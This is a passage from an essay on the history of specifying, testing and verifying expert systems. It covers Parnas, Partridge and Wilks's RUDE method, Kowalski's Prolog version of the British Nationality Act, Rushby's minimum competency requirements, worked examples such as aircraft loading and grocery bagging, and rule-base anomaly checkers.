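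Parnas was therefore right about the program's structure, but he did not show that conventional methods would have done better. He said he had good reason to believe that a well-engineered program could replace R1, but he did not give the reason or mention DEC's failed attempts to write one. Those attempts may have been poorly engineered. Still, the experts who knew the problem best chose other remedies. DEC kept the rules and organised them better. Neumann, in *Configuration Expert Systems* (1988), compared XCON with three other configuration programs and favoured a design that still used expert knowledge but was very different from conventional rules.

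### Partridge and Wilks's defence of trial and error

If nobody can list the special cases in advance, it is unreasonable to demand a complete specification before programming starts. This is the main argument of Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*. They do not cite Parnas. They were answering Dijkstra, Hoare and others who treated specification and proof as the only serious way to program, and they thought that many AI researchers were trying to live up to this ideal because they suspected that their own methods were inadequate. The paper distinguishes three ways of working:

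| Method | What one needs before programming | How one judges the program |
|---|---|---|
| SPIV (Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify) | A complete formal specification | By proving that the program meets it |
| SAT (complete Specification And Testability) | A complete specification | By running it, since each result is clearly right or wrong |
| RUDE (Run-Understand-Debug-Edit) | A rough idea of the task | By running it, deciding whether the results are adequate and changing it |

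Partridge and Wilks introduced SAT because hardly anyone in industry proved programs correct, and critics might therefore call SPIV a straw man. A payroll programmer may never prove anything, but can still say whether a particular payslip is correct. Even proposals that seemed to allow for experiment usually assumed that a program's results could be judged this way. Rapid prototyping, for example, means building a quick version of a program to learn what the real one should do. Partridge and Wilks objected that its supporters expected a single trial to reveal enough for a full specification.

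Partridge and Wilks's main example is natural language. Specifying in advance which English sentences a program must understand would require a procedure that decides whether a given string of words is meaningful. Wilks had argued in 1971 that no such procedure could work, because people can always produce a meaningful sentence outside any given description. Suppose a program contains the rule that only people complain, and a landlord says "the piano in flat 3 has complained again", meaning the pianist. A programmer could add an exception for instruments that stand for their players, but somebody will soon say something else that the rules do not cover. Partridge and Wilks thought that understanding language meant relaxing the rules sensibly in such cases.

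The argument is convincing against a complete specification of English, but some of a language program's behavior can still be specified. An airline could list the requests its booking system must handle and have it reject everything else. Like a specification, a finished program is a fixed description, so people will eventually say something it handles badly, however it was developed. Partridge and Wilks accepted this and wanted to replace correctness with adequacy. In their view, a sentence may have several more or less adequate readings in its context, and a good program finds one of them.

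Adequacy is harder to test than correctness, as R1's experts found when they disagreed about configurations. Partridge and Wilks defined adequacy loosely, as a lack of major inadequacies in performance. Partridge's *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* introduced three further views in 1990, when the question was still open. Roger Needham compared AI to chemical engineering and thought AI should stop worrying about its foundations. Karen Sparck Jones examined what adequacy means for AI programs and how it differs from correctness. McCarthy complained that the field had no agreed standards for evaluating its research.

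### What RUDE still lacked

Partridge and Wilks did not claim that trial and error was good enough as it stood. They called their aim a disciplined form of AI's traditional "hacking", and listed what was missing:

- a way to work out, from watching a program run, which parts of it are responsible for what it does;
- a way to produce more and more general descriptions of a program that already exists;
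- "structured growth", meaning ways to add to a program without making it steadily more disordered;
- a test of adequacy;
- a strategy for changing a program step by step, guided by general descriptions of it.

They admitted that a version of RUDE that produced reliable and comprehensible programs was "not close at hand". This concedes much of Parnas's case, because he objected to the programs that people were actually writing. They answered that the alternative might be no AI software at all.

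R1 shows why structured growth matters, and later researchers made some progress with it. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes a method for maintaining medium and large rule bases. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception that applies only where that rule would have fired, so the correction cannot disturb the rest of the program. Richards says that earlier builders gave little thought to maintenance because they expected thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model, the assumption Partridge and Wilks had attacked.

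Parnas partly agreed with them about this, at least for ordinary software. He had led a project to rebuild a US Navy program using the best academic methods, including precise requirements and formal specifications for every module. In 1977 the Navy expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. Parnas reported that he could write complete and precise requirements, but that people often do not know what to require until they can "play with the system". Knowing this in advance is easy only when they have built something similar before. He still thought it worth writing the requirements first. Partridge and Wilks noted a suggestion that RUDE might suit much of conventional software better than SPIV or SAT.

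### Kowalski and the British Nationality Act

Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, argued in *Software Engineering and Artificial Intelligence in New Generation Computing* (1984) for using both trial and error and formal specification, but at different stages. He held that a good programmer starts from a formal specification and implements it correctly the first time, but that trial and error is unavoidable in working out what the specification should contain. Even mathematicians develop their axioms that way. He proposed writing the analysis of a problem as logical rules that a computer can run, so that users could see the consequences of their requirements before anyone wrote a program.

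His group tried this on the British Nationality Act and wrote about 80 per cent of its roughly 70 pages in the logic-based language Prolog. The Act begins by making a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen. Slightly reworded, the first attempt at a rule was straightforward:

```
P has British citizenship if:
    P's birth was in the United Kingdom, on day D
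    D is later than commencement
    Q is P's mother or father
    Q had British citizenship on day D
```

"Commencement" is the date on which the Act took effect. The rule looked correct until the group reached the next section, on children born abroad. That section requires a parent to be a citizen "otherwise than by descent", so it matters how the parent became a citizen. The group had to change the first rule to say that P acquires citizenship under a particular section on a particular date. The changed rule did not establish whether P was still a citizen later, so they added a rule that is implicit in the Act: a person who acquired citizenship on an earlier date still has it if they are alive and have neither renounced it nor been deprived of it.

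In practice this is close to RUDE. The researchers wrote something, found it was wrong, worked out why and changed it. The result is easier to understand than R1's rule base, because a lawyer can compare each rule with a section of the Act. It is also open to proof, since Kowalski used the same logic for the analysis, the specification and the program. Where the rules ran too slowly, programmers could transform them into a faster program by steps guaranteed to preserve correctness. Kowalski thought software engineers were right to criticise AI techniques that had no logical foundation and could not be proved correct.

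Partridge and Wilks were not satisfied, because they read Kowalski as still expecting the analysis to end in a complete formal specification, which placed him with SAT or even SPIV. Legislation suits his approach unusually well, because Parliament has already written the rules down and tries to avoid ambiguity. Even so, the Act leaves some matters undefined. A government minister decides whether a person is "ordinarily resident" in the country, and Kowalski's system would have to consult an expert. In conversational English, almost every sentence might need that kind of judgement.

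### Doubts about proof

The case for SPIV also depends on how much confidence a proof can give. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem only after others have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used the result. They thought nobody would do this for the verification of an ordinary program, which is long and interests almost no one. Partridge and Wilks agreed, and added that standards of proof in mathematics have changed over time and that there was no striking example of a useful AI program that people trusted because of a proof.

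The argument is much weaker if a machine checks the proof, because a machine does not get bored. Rushby answers the argument by comparing a prover to an obstinately sceptical colleague. The flawed clock proof had been published in a journal, so it had already been through the social process that De Millo and his colleagues valued. But judging whether a specification is what people need still requires readers who know the subject, such as the factory manager who objected to R1's extra components.

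The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that a proof concerns an abstract program, while a running program is a physical process in a particular machine. For example, the instruction x := x + 1 always produces a larger number in ordinary arithmetic, but on many computers, adding 1 to the largest number that fits in the memory produces a negative one. A verifier can include this in the axioms, but the proof will always depend on other assumptions that only experience can support, such as that the chip works as its manual describes. The article angered many researchers in verification, who thought that they had never claimed otherwise. Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies just as well to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which assume that the steel is as strong as the supplier promised. It is a reason to test verified programs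 as well, rather than to give up proof.

Parnas also had doubts about proof, so he does not count as a supporter of SPIV. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did well-defined mathematical tasks. (Researchers have since verified much larger programs.) He distrusted large proofs that only their author had read, a view close to that of De Millo and his colleagues. He knew of no way to prove that a program would work after unknown hardware failures, and a missile defence system would have to work with part of its equipment destroyed. Since nobody could write a trustworthy specification of the system, he also did not know what a proof would mean.

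### When a heuristic is safe

Three decades later, Parnas explained more exactly what he would accept. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) allows heuristics in two situations. In one, the specification permits several acceptable answers, and the heuristic only chooses among them or decides which to present first. In the other, the program searches until it either finds a solution or establishes that there is none, and the heuristic only speeds up the search. The slides for his talk *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2018) combine the two into one condition, that the correctness of the results must not depend on the correctness of the heuristic choices.

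A school timetabling program illustrates the condition. It might place the largest classes first because they are hardest to fit in. If this is a bad idea for a particular school, the search takes longer, but any timetable it finds is still free of clashes. R1 fails the condition because it placed each component where its rules indicated, without searching through alternatives and checking them, so an error in a rule led to an error in the configuration.

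The condition is not enough when time is short. A slow search for a timetable is a nuisance, but a missile-defence program that finds the right answer too late has failed. Even a heuristic that only affects speed can then determine whether the system works, so one would need to prove a limit on how long the search can take.

Parnas's best example is an argument about a doctoral thesis from the early days of AI, which described a program that used heuristics to build parsers (programs that analyse the structure of a text according to a grammar). Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, cited it as a good thesis because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Robert Floyd cited it as a bad one because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that known mathematical methods handled more. The second objection was about performance, but the first would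 have applied even if the program had outperformed its rivals, because its users had no way of knowing when it would fail.

In his own article, Parnas extended his criticism to machine learning, in which programs use data to improve, and called its algorithms heuristics that may fail in unusual situations. He also wrote that conventional programs were generally more efficient than artificial neural networks, that mathematical algorithms had outperformed such networks in several experiments, and that recognising distorted characters was still an unsolved problem. These judgements about performance are now outdated, but his warning about reliability does not depend on them. He thought that programs that almost always work could be especially dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice a failure. In a reply to a reader's letter, printed in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates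 AI Risks*, he said that his concern was with programs that AI methods produced without a solid mathematical model.

Parnas did not object to AI where a wrong answer does no damage, as when a personal assistant misunderstands a request. This leaves him closer to Partridge and Wilks than their general statements suggest, because they never claimed that RUDE could produce programs with guarantees. They hoped that it might one day produce programs reliable enough for serious use, whereas Parnas thought that only mathematical analysis of the problem could do so. R1 does not settle this disagreement. Trial and error made it good enough for DEC's factories, where people could correct a bad layout before it reached a customer, but nobody showed that the same process could make a program safe where a single mistake would be disastrous.

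Rushby suggested a way to use proof without first settling what counts as a correct answer. The specification can be partial, although people usually assume that verification must cover everything a program is supposed to do. One can prove just that the program does certain things right, or that it never does certain things wrong. Some properties are worth proving because they are easy to prove, such as that a program never looks for the eleventh item in a list of ten, and others because a failure could kill people or lose a great deal of money. A translation program has no complete specification, and two good translators may disagree about its output, but one can still try to prove that it never sends a confidential document to anyone outside the office.

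## What can be specified when the right answer cannot?

Rushby's idea of proving only part of what a program should do came out of work for NASA, which was interested in AI programs that would help airline pilots detect and diagnose faults and manage fuel and thrust. No such program was flying yet. NASA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to study how to assure the quality of AI software. The study produced Rushby's survey in 1988 and a second report, on formal verification, a year later.

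In the workshop paper *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby (1988) argued that for many systems, the important question before deployment is how badly they can fail, rather than how well they work. This is obvious for an aircraft, but he thought it applied wherever certain failures could cause harm out of proportion to the system's everyday benefits.

### Four sources of unreliability

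The survey gives four reasons why expert systems were hard to trust. One is that people built them by continual tinkering, with no stated objectives for judging when they had finished. Another is that the systems depend on recorded knowledge, which is hard to collect. Rushby cites psychological evidence that people often cannot report accurately how they think, and that an engineer's choice of notation influences what the engineer learns from the expert.

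The other two reasons would remain even if every rule were true. One is that the inference engine chooses unpredictably between competing rules. The other is that the engine may be unsound, meaning it can draw false conclusions from true statements. Rushby's example is Prolog, whose interpreters omitted a step called the occurs check to save time. Suppose a Prolog program contains only the fact that every number X is smaller than next(X), and somebody asks whether any number Y is smaller than itself. To match the question with the fact, Prolog has to make Y equal to next(Y). The occurs check would reject this match because Y appears inside its own definition, but without the check, Prolog accepts it and wrongly answers yes.

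Few people were working on any of this. Rushby quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in which customers did not require verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because customers did not require it.

### Service, desired competency and minimum competency

Testing and proof both need a statement of what counts as a failure. Expert systems usually had none, so their failures could go unnoticed. A wrong diagnosis of a patient or an engine may look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or takes the engine apart.

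Rushby proposed dividing the requirements for an AI program into three groups. Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as the format of the input and output, the speed, and what explanations the program must offer. They can be as exact as those for any other software. Desired competency requirements describe how well the program should perform, usually by comparison with people, for example "diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts". He accepted that these might have to stay vague. Minimum competency requirements limit how badly the program may perform, and he hoped these could often be precise.

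His main example is AALPS, an SRI program that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best plan, let alone check that a given plan was the best. But a plan must at least keep the aircraft within its trim limits at every stage of unloading, because crews sometimes drop the equipment by parachute, and a heavy vehicle shifts the aircraft's centre of gravity as it moves towards the rear door.

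The check is simple compared with the planning, as an example with invented numbers shows. An empty aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and balances at position 0. It carries a 12-tonne vehicle and a 4-tonne vehicle, which leave through a door 12 metres behind that point. The centre of gravity must stay within 2 metres of position 0. It equals the sum of each weight times its position, divided by the total weight, where positions behind the balance point are negative.

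| Stage | Plan A: heavy vehicle at +3 m, light one at −9 m | Plan B: light vehicle at +9 m, heavy one at −3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Fully loaded | 0 | 0 |
| Rear vehicle at the door | −0.2 m | −1.9 m |
| Rear vehicle gone | +0.7 m | +0.8 m |
| Other vehicle at the door | −2.8 m | −1.1 m |

Both plans balance perfectly at take-off, but plan A breaks the limit when the heavy vehicle reaches the door with nothing left in front to balance it. A checking program can reject plan A using only this arithmetic, regardless of how the planner produced it.

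Rushby described two ways to use such a requirement. A separate program can check each plan, or someone can prove that the planner never produces a plan that breaks the limit. The check is much easier, and it may be enough in a planning office, where a rejected plan only means running the planner again. Either way, the planner can use any heuristics, because they affect how much equipment fits on board but not whether the aircraft stays balanced. This is close to the condition Parnas later set for using heuristics safely.

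This works because an acceptable plan is easy to recognise. Classification is harder, because if a program sorts aircraft into friendly and hostile, everything known about telling them apart is already in its rule base, so there is no independent statement of the right answer to check it against. Rushby thought a specification could still exclude some disastrous answers. One requirement might be that the program always classifies an aircraft as hostile if its fire-control radar has locked onto you, whatever the other evidence. Another might be that the program's internal records never list the same radar track as both a ship and a plane, even for a moment.

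### Testing the part that stays vague

The desired competency requirement still needs testing, and where nobody has a good theory of the subject, Rushby saw little alternative to comparing the program with people. The developers of MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, did this carefully by mixing its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and having a panel of experts judge them all. The experts accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5 per cent of any one person's. MYCIN and all nine people would have failed if the developers had set a standard of 90 per cent in advance.

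However, the evaluation used only ten cases, which may be enough to suggest that a program can perform like an expert but give little indication of how often it goes badly wrong. If a program makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of ten, the chance that ten randomly chosen cases will include no such mistake is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. If it makes one in a hundred, the chance is about 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, one would need about 300 cases without such a mistake.

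Large tests take a lot of expert judges' time. In an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, the experts took a year to return all their booklets. Rushby proposed looking for bad answers instead of grading good ones, because it is much easier to spot an absurd recommendation than to decide which of two sensible ones is better. He also recommended making small changes to existing cases to see whether the answers changed a lot. MYCIN's developers had similarly varied the numbers that expressed confidence in its rules, and found that the exact values made little difference.

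Another easy comparison came from psychology, where researchers had found that simple formulas, which multiply each piece of evidence by a weight and add up the results, often predict better than experts do. In one experiment at the University of Oregon, judges' predictions of students' grades had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual grades, while the predictions of a formula that weighted all the evidence equally had a correlation of 0.60. Rushby suggested using such formulas as a minimum standard, since there is little point in building a complicated expert system that cannot clearly beat one. In the only direct comparison he knew of, on predicting the severity of hailstorms, the expert system scored 0.38 over 453 cases and the best formula scored 0.36.

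Machines allow a better test than any of these, because engineers often have an accurate mathematical model of how a machine works. Consider a circuit with 50 parts, each of which either works or does not. In principle, one could diagnose it by trying every combination of broken parts in the model until one produced the observed symptoms, but there are 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a thousand million million. A practical diagnostic program has to take short cuts. To test the program, though, one needs to run the model only once per case:

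1. Choose some parts to break in the model.
2. Calculate the symptoms that the broken circuit would show.
3. Give only the symptoms to the diagnostic program.
4. Compare its diagnosis with the parts chosen in step 1.

A computer can repeat this thousands of times without an expert. Rushby reports one such test, in which a hand-written rule base for a satellite's power system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The comparison in step 4 must allow for different faults that produce identical symptoms. If two fuses in a row protect a lamp, the lamp goes out whichever one blows, so naming either fuse should count as correct. The method cannot test for faults that the model leaves out.

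### Will the grocery bag break?

To show that one can prove a minimum requirement for a rule base, Rushby borrowed a toy expert system from a textbook by Patrick Winston. It packs groceries into bags, starting with the large items and going on to the medium and then the small ones. Three of its rules, slightly shortened, are:

```
Large:   if a bag is empty or holds only large items, and is not full,
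         put a large item in it
Medium:  if a bag is empty or holds only medium items, and is not full,
         put a medium item in it
Small:   if a bag is not full,
         put a small item in it
```

Winston did not define "full", so Rushby defined a bag as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items, 24 small items or a mixture that takes up the same space. He also assumed that a bag may break if it holds 30 lb or more. The exact weight of each item is unknown, but large items weigh at most 4 lb, and medium and small items weigh at most 2 lb. The question is whether these rules will ever overload a bag.

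Rushby argued that testing could not settle this. The shop in the example sells six products, so there are 6<sup>r</sup> possible sequences of r items, and about 8 × 10<sup>77</sup> sequences of up to 100 items. That count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because if the order of the items makes no difference, there are only about 1.7 billion baskets, which a computer could check. But the result would cover only those six products and baskets of up to 100 items, while a proof of a few lines can cover every basket.

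Like the proof of Hoare's division program, this proof uses an invariant, which is that every bag weighs less than 30 lb. The invariant is true at the start because the bags are empty. The remaining step is to show that no rule can make it false.

- The large-item rule applies only to a bag with at most five large items and nothing else. Such a bag weighs at most 5 × 4 = 20 lb, and the new item brings it to at most 24 lb.
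- The medium-item rule applies only to a bag with at most 11 medium items and nothing else. It weighs at most 11 × 2 = 22 lb before the rule applies and 24 lb afterwards.
- The small-item rule applies to any bag that is not full. A bag with 14 small items of 2 lb each weighs 28 lb, which satisfies the invariant, and it is not full because it has room for 24. The rule can add another 2 lb item and bring the weight to exactly 30 lb.

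So the proof fails at the small-item rule. A failed proof doesn't show that the program is unsafe, because the program might never reach the state that causes the trouble, but in this case it can. If a customer buys only fifteen small items weighing 2 lb each, the program has no large or medium items, so it starts on the small ones with an empty bag. The bag is still not full after fourteen items, so the rule can keep choosing it, and the fifteenth brings it to 30 lb. If the customer buys 24 such items, the bag may end up with 48 lb in it. This can happen because the definition of "full" measures space, and small items can be heavy for their size.

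Rushby observed that the shop needed either stronger bags or a stricter rule. One possible repair is to keep a cautious estimate of each bag's weight, without weighing anything, by counting 4 lb for every large item and 2 lb for every other item. The small-item rule would then also require the bag's estimate to be no more than 26 lb.

The proof that the repair works replaces the invariant with a slightly stronger one: the estimate for every bag is at most 28 lb. The estimate is 0 for an empty bag. After the large-item or medium-item rule, it is at most 24 lb, by the same calculations as before. The small-item rule now applies only when the estimate is at most 26 lb, and it adds 2 lb, so the result is at most 28 lb. No rule can therefore break the new invariant. Since a bag never weighs more than its estimate, no bag reaches 30 lb. A bag of small items now holds at most 14 instead of 24.

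Each rule in this tiny example looks sensible, and a mixed basket will often be fine, so running a few typical baskets could easily miss the fault. The proof shows which rule is at fault, and the point where it breaks down leads directly to a basket that overloads a bag.

### Proofs that hold whichever rule goes first

The grocery proof shows that each rule is safe whenever it can apply, so it does not depend on how the inference engine chooses between rules. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) made this a general approach, which they called approximate semantics, in the second SRI report, *Formal verification of AI software*. A semantics is an exact account of what the programs in a language do. For a rule language, a complete semantics would have to describe the conflict-resolution strategy, which is how the engine chooses between rules and can be very complicated. Rushby and Crow (1990) explain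 in a follow-up study, *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, that an approximate semantics leaves some of this out. In the version they tried, the engine may choose any rule that applies, so anything proved holds under every strategy.

One can prove invariants this way, and limits on what may change in a single step. For example, one can prove that a program never switches off one control unit while the other is already off. But programs often don't work properly without the strategy. In the earlier disk drive example, a specific rule about heavy drives overrode a general rule about all drives. An approximate semantics allows the general rule to go first, so one could not prove that heavy drives end up at the bottom, even if they always do in practice.

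Rushby and Whitehurst also identified two ways of writing formal specifications for different classes of expert system: constraint satisfaction and model inversion. A constraint-satisfaction problem is a list of conditions, and any answer that meets them all is acceptable. Loading an aircraft is one such problem, with the trim limit as one of the conditions.

Model inversion suits diagnosis because a model of a machine predicts its behaviour from which parts are working, and diagnosis works back from the observed behaviour to the parts that must have failed. The model can therefore serve as a specification even when the right answer for each case is not known in advance. A diagnosis is acceptable if putting it into the model reproduces what the machine did.

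The 1989 report also developed a formal definition of consistency. Rushby had complained the year before that programs for finding contradictions in rule bases had no such definition, and that the usual one from logic was unsuitable. Take the rules "if an aircraft is on the list, it is friendly" and "if an aircraft is on the list and its radar has locked on, it is not friendly". In logic these are consistent, since both are true if no aircraft on the list ever locks on. In a program they are a problem, because if a listed aircraft does lock on, the program will conclude that it is both friendly and not friendly.

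A related question is whether a program reaches the same result whichever rule goes first. Rushby and Whitehurst had conjectured that a standard test from another branch of computer science, the study of rewriting systems, could answer it. Rushby and Crow showed that it could not, with examples like this one, in which each rule replaces one fact with another:

```
replace A with B
replace A with C
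replace B with D
replace C with D, unless E is present
```

If the program starts with A alone, it ends with D by either route. The standard test checks only rules that compete for the same fact. Here those are the two rules for A, and because B and C both lead to D, the program passes. But if the program starts with A and E, it reaches D through B and gets stuck at C by the other route. Priorities between rules cause the same problem. This was a real setback because most practical rule languages had priorities or "unless" conditions.

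### A trial on an astronaut's backpack

Rushby and Crow wanted to try minimum competency requirements on a real program. NASA gave them a prototype for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let astronauts fly outside the space shuttle. Two control units, one on each side, turned the pilot's commands into thruster firings. The prototype, 104 rules written in the rule language CLIPS, was supposed to detect when a control unit failed and switch to a backup mode. Its developers had meant it only as a demonstration and had not tested it thoroughly.

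The researchers proposed four minimum requirements for programs of this type:

1. They must not miss faults of certain stated kinds.
2. They must not report faults that do not exist.
3. After a fault, they must leave the system working, or at least safe.
4. They must never make the system unsafe while looking for the fault.

The prototype diagnosed faults by inverting a simple model. If the pilot commands a positive pitch, for example, the control unit on side A should fire two specific thrusters and no others. The program looked up the expected firings in what was effectively a table, compared them with the actual firings, and flagged the control unit as faulty if they differed.

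The program did not meet the first requirement. If a thruster fired without any command from the pilot, which is clearly a fault, the program went into an endless loop. If the pilot gave two commands at once, it reported, without testing anything, that everything was working. Rushby and Crow also had doubts about the fourth requirement. After a failure on one side, the program always tried that side's backup mode first. They suspected that the backup would usually be faulty too, so the test might fire the wrong thrusters with an astronaut attached. Trying the other side first would have been safer.

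The researchers also tried to prove that the program went through its tests in the right order, but the proof failed. At one point, the rule for testing a control unit and the rule for declaring it sound could both apply. The program worked only because the test rule came earlier in the file and that version of CLIPS happened to apply earlier rules first, which the manual warned programmers not to count on. When the researchers moved the rules around, the program flagged side A as possibly faulty, never tested it and declared it sound. A proof under approximate semantics could not have succeeded, because the program was wrong under some of the orders that the language allowed.

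The prototype was a poor test of minimum competency requirements because it did no heuristic search and followed a fixed, fully specifiable procedure. Rushby and Crow reproduced it in 100 lines of BASIC, whereas the original took 1,500 lines of CLIPS. They concluded that the prototype was not AI software in any meaningful sense. The trial was more informative about rule languages, which people had promoted as easy to understand without knowing how the computer would carry out the rules. Two specialists who studied every rule of this program could not explain its behaviour until they had experimented with the inference engine.

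Waldinger and Stickel (1992) continued SRI's work on the problem in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*. They translated rules into logical axioms, so that questions such as whether a program always stops became statements to prove. Rushby's division of requirements also lasted. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* notes that the literature recommends separating minimum from desired functionality. Its example of something a system must never do comes from a vehicle-loading program.

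### Who sets the minimum, and is it enough?

In the easiest examples, physics sets the minimum. An aircraft becomes unstable beyond a certain point, and a bag breaks at a certain weight, whatever anyone would prefer. The rule about radar, however, involves a choice. If a friendly pilot locks on by mistake, a program that obeys the rule will call the aircraft hostile, and the ship may shoot it down. The rule protects the ship at some risk to its allies, and a logician has no special authority to make that choice. The choice is also hard to get right. Rushby mentions a claim that in the Falklands War, British ships did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the radar signature belonged to France, a NATO ally. Argentina had bought the missiles, but to anyone who did not expect that, treating allies' missiles as friendly would have looked like a reasonable safety rule.

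A program can also meet its minimum requirements and be useless. A loading program that leaves every vehicle on the runway never upsets an aircraft's trim. The repaired grocery program might get stuck. Suppose another rule opens a new bag only when the old one is full. The repaired rule stops adding to a bag after 14 small items, but the bag still has space, so the program doesn't open a new one. The remaining groceries stay on the counter, even though the proof that no bag breaks is still correct.

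A specification can also require some progress, for example that every item ends up in a bag. The backpack requirements do this by ruling out both missed faults and false alarms. A program could meet one of these requirements by always reporting a fault, or the other by never reporting one, but to meet both it has to be right about every fault of the stated kinds. Together, these minimum requirements form a complete specification for those faults, which is possible for a control unit because engineers know how it should behave. For most of the tasks that interested AI researchers, Rushby expected to prove the minimum and test the rest, so judging whether the program was any good would still depend on tests like MYCIN's.

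How much this protects people depends on which failures are dangerous. In aircraft loading, a disastrous plan is easy to tell from a poor one. One could also prove that a medical program never prescribes a drug to which the patient's record shows an allergy. But a patient with a serious infection can also die because the program chose a drug that does not work, and ruling that out would require specifying the right treatment, which nobody could do. Rushby did not claim otherwise, and he thought that systems based only on experts' "war stories", with no explicit model of the subject, were not ready for serious use. He also thought that the software with the strictest requirements should behave least like AI.

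MYCIN only gave advice, so a doctor could in principle catch a bad prescription. Rushby was not much reassured by such arrangements. He repeated a piece of folklore that users either ignore advisory programs or rely on them completely.

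## Which faults can be found by checking a rule base?

Nobody can prove that an expert system meets a minimum competency requirement until someone writes the requirement, and most builders of expert systems never did. But some faults can be found without one. If a rule base both recommends and forbids a drug for the same patient, it contains a fault, whatever the right treatment is. From the late 1970s, researchers wrote programs that search rule bases for faults of this kind. Most of these programs need no test cases, no specification and very little information about medicine or engineering.

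### From test cases to tables

TEIRESIAS, an early program for correcting MYCIN's rules, did rely on test cases. As Davis (1979) describes in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, a doctor ran MYCIN on a case and marked the conclusions that were wrong. In Davis's example, MYCIN had wrongly listed a bacterium as a possible cause of an infection. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only when the organism's family was unknown. The doctor answered that MYCIN should have identified the family. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have done so, and the doctor confirmed that neither fitted the case. That left a missing rule as the explanation, and the doctor typed one in. (Davis had staged the fault by deleting a rule beforehand.)

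This procedure finds only the faults that show up in some case. TEIRESIAS could also check a new rule without a case, by comparing it with a record of which conditions usually appeared together in MYCIN's rules. If every rule about two particular symptoms also mentioned the patient's age, TEIRESIAS suggested adding age to a new rule that left it out. Such a suggestion is based only on the pattern in existing rules, and the new rule may be correct without the extra condition.

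In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) describe a checker for the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system they were building to advise Stanford doctors on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. They wanted to check the rules before the system could run any cases. According to Preece's survey *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, their checker is generally believed to be the first verification tool for such systems. It collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, lists the conditions they use, and builds a table with an entry for every combination of conditions.

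For example, seven ONCOCIN rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan using three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts permit a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. The checker found two rules that gave the same dose in the same situation. It also found that no rule covered two of the eight possible combinations, both for patients with low blood counts. Finally, it found a conflict between two rules for a patient with low counts in a later cycle, just after radiation. One rule repeated the previous dose up to a fixed limit, while the other reduced it because of the blood counts. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the order of the rules could decide whether the patient got the reduced dose.

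*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, reports what the team found by running the checker while writing ONCOCIN's rules. The checker found cases that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundant rules, which usually arose because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and while discussing why it was meaningless, the team realised that several yes-or-no facts were really different values of a single variable. The checker also helped the specialists understand the program, because they found its tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

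### Six kinds of anomaly

*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues at Lockheed, 1985) extended the list of faults. It describes a program, CHECK, that compares every rule with every other, which means 124,750 pairs for 500 rules. CHECK also follows chains of rules to find any that lead back to their starting point. The table gives invented examples, set in a library, of the main faults such programs look for.

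| Anomaly | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing one rule changes no conclusion | If a member is an adult and a student, lend the book. If a member is a student and an adult, lend the book. |
| Conflict | Both rules apply to the same case, with incompatible conclusions | If a member is a student, lend the book. If a member is a student, do not lend the book. |
| Subsumption | The conclusions are the same, but one rule has an extra condition | If a member is a student, lend the book. If a member is a student and an adult, lend the book. |
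| Circularity | The conclusions lead back to the conditions | If someone has a card, they are a member. If someone is a member, they have a card. |
| Missing case | No rule covers a possible case | If a member is under 12, issue a junior card. If a member is over 12, issue an adult card. |
| Unreachable conclusion | The conclusion is neither an answer nor a condition of another rule | If someone teaches and has tenure, they are a "profesor". If someone is a "professor", lend for a year. |

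The last term comes from inference engines that start with a question and work backwards through the rules. Such an engine would never reach the rule with the spelling mistake.

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call these anomalies rather than errors, because they are only symptoms of possible errors. In the subsumption example, the extra rule may be harmless, or somebody may have left a condition out of the shorter rule. Circular rules do no damage if the user can supply one of the facts and the inference engine stops when it meets a loop. A missing case may be one that never occurs, such as a pregnant man, but a checker can exclude it only if somebody has declared the two facts incompatible.

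The harm redundancy does depends on the engine. If the engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, a duplicate causes trouble only when somebody changes one copy and forgets the other. MYCIN combined evidence from all the rules that applied, so two copies of a rule that gives a diagnosis a weight of 0.3 would give it 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51, with no new evidence from the patient. Suwa and colleagues thought conflict was the only inconsistency on their list that was certain to be an error.

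### A contradiction that no pair reveals

Comparing pairs is not enough even for conflicts. Rushby shows this with an example that uses only letters, but one can read it as the emergency rules for a building:

```
P or Q gives A      if there is a fire or a bomb threat, evacuate
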